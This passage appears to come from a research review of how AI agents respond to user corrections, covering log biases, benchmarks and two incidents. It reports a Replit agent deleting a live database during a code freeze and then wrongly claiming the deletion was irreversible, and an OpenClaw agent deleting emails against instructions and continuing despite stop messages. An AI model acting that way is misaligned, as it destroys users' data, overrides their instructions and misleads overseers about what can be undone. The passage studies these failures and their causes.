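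*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes two patterns relevant to corrections. In one, the user keeps correcting the model and keeps getting much the same answer. In the other, which the paper calls the "walkaway", the user stops writing. If a user leaves after one failed correction, the log may look the same as a satisfied user's.

Abandoned sessions could change the results a lot. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if another 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, and to 51.2 if another 30% had. Developers may also fix small mistakes themselves without mentioning them, so the logs probably undercount faulty code more than violated instructions.

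Complaints on forums have the opposite bias, since satisfied users rarely post. One on OpenAI's forum, *Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*, describes an assistant that goes back to earlier interpretations and repeats mistakes the user has already corrected. This closely matches the failures seen in the laboratory, but one user's account cannot show how common such failures are.

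Even when a user objects, researchers can rarely tell from the log whether the objection was right. An agent that changes its work may be fixing its own mistake or accepting the user's, so researchers usually cannot calculate a correction rate or a yield rate. *SWE-Together* (2026) partly avoids this problem by turning real coding sessions into repeatable tasks. It scores the finished work separately from the amount of correction the agent needed, giving explicit corrections full weight and gentler nudges less. The benchmark can compare agents on the same task, but it has to replace the real user with a simulated one.

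The developers in both coding studies are also not typical, because they chose to publish their sessions. About 69% of the SWE-chat data came from Claude Code. The results may not apply to private company projects or to people who use agents for other work.

### Agents that carried on

News reports tend to cover dramatic failures, so they don't show how often failures happen. In the logs of Tang and colleagues, only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. But individual incidents can show whether an instruction failed in the model or in the software around it.

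In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should not change anything, but it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Dhaka Stream reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and acknowledged that changes during a freeze were a problem.

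The agent probably still had the instruction and did not follow it. According to SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025), it later quoted a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" and wrote that it had disregarded it. Lemkin had also complained about earlier violations of code freezes.

A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, and the agent may have read the directive again only when Lemkin questioned it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that there was no way to undo the deletion. Masad said Replit had backups, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore both the code and the database.

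In the second incident, in February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through messaging apps. Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. The agent started deleting emails anyway, and then it didn't stop when Yue told it to. Screenshots that Willison (2026) described on a software blog show it still running commands as Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

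According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and the original instruction was lost in the process. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, which fits this explanation.

The later messages probably did not reach the model while it was deleting emails. *Streaming and queue mode*, a guide by an OpenClaw user, explains that the default setting at the time held new messages until the agent finished its current run. The software did recognise some stop commands directly. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. But Yue's messages were worded differently. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that".

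This explanation is inferred from how the software worked and has not been confirmed. If it is right, the model had not received the corrections, so the failure to stop is not evidence of how the model responds to corrections.

Products still differ in when they deliver a message sent while the agent is working. In Replit's *Message Queue*, a follow-up waits until the agent has finished its turn unless the user chooses "Steer now". OpenClaw now normally passes new messages to the model before its next decision, though any command already running finishes first. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) also lets users on some connections correct GPT-6 Astra before it has finished a response.

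Faster delivery gives the model a chance to use the correction, but the model still has to act on it in the middle of a task. Wu and colleagues found that this was harder the later an update arrived. Replit also has a Stop button, which interrupts the work without relying on the model to follow a message.
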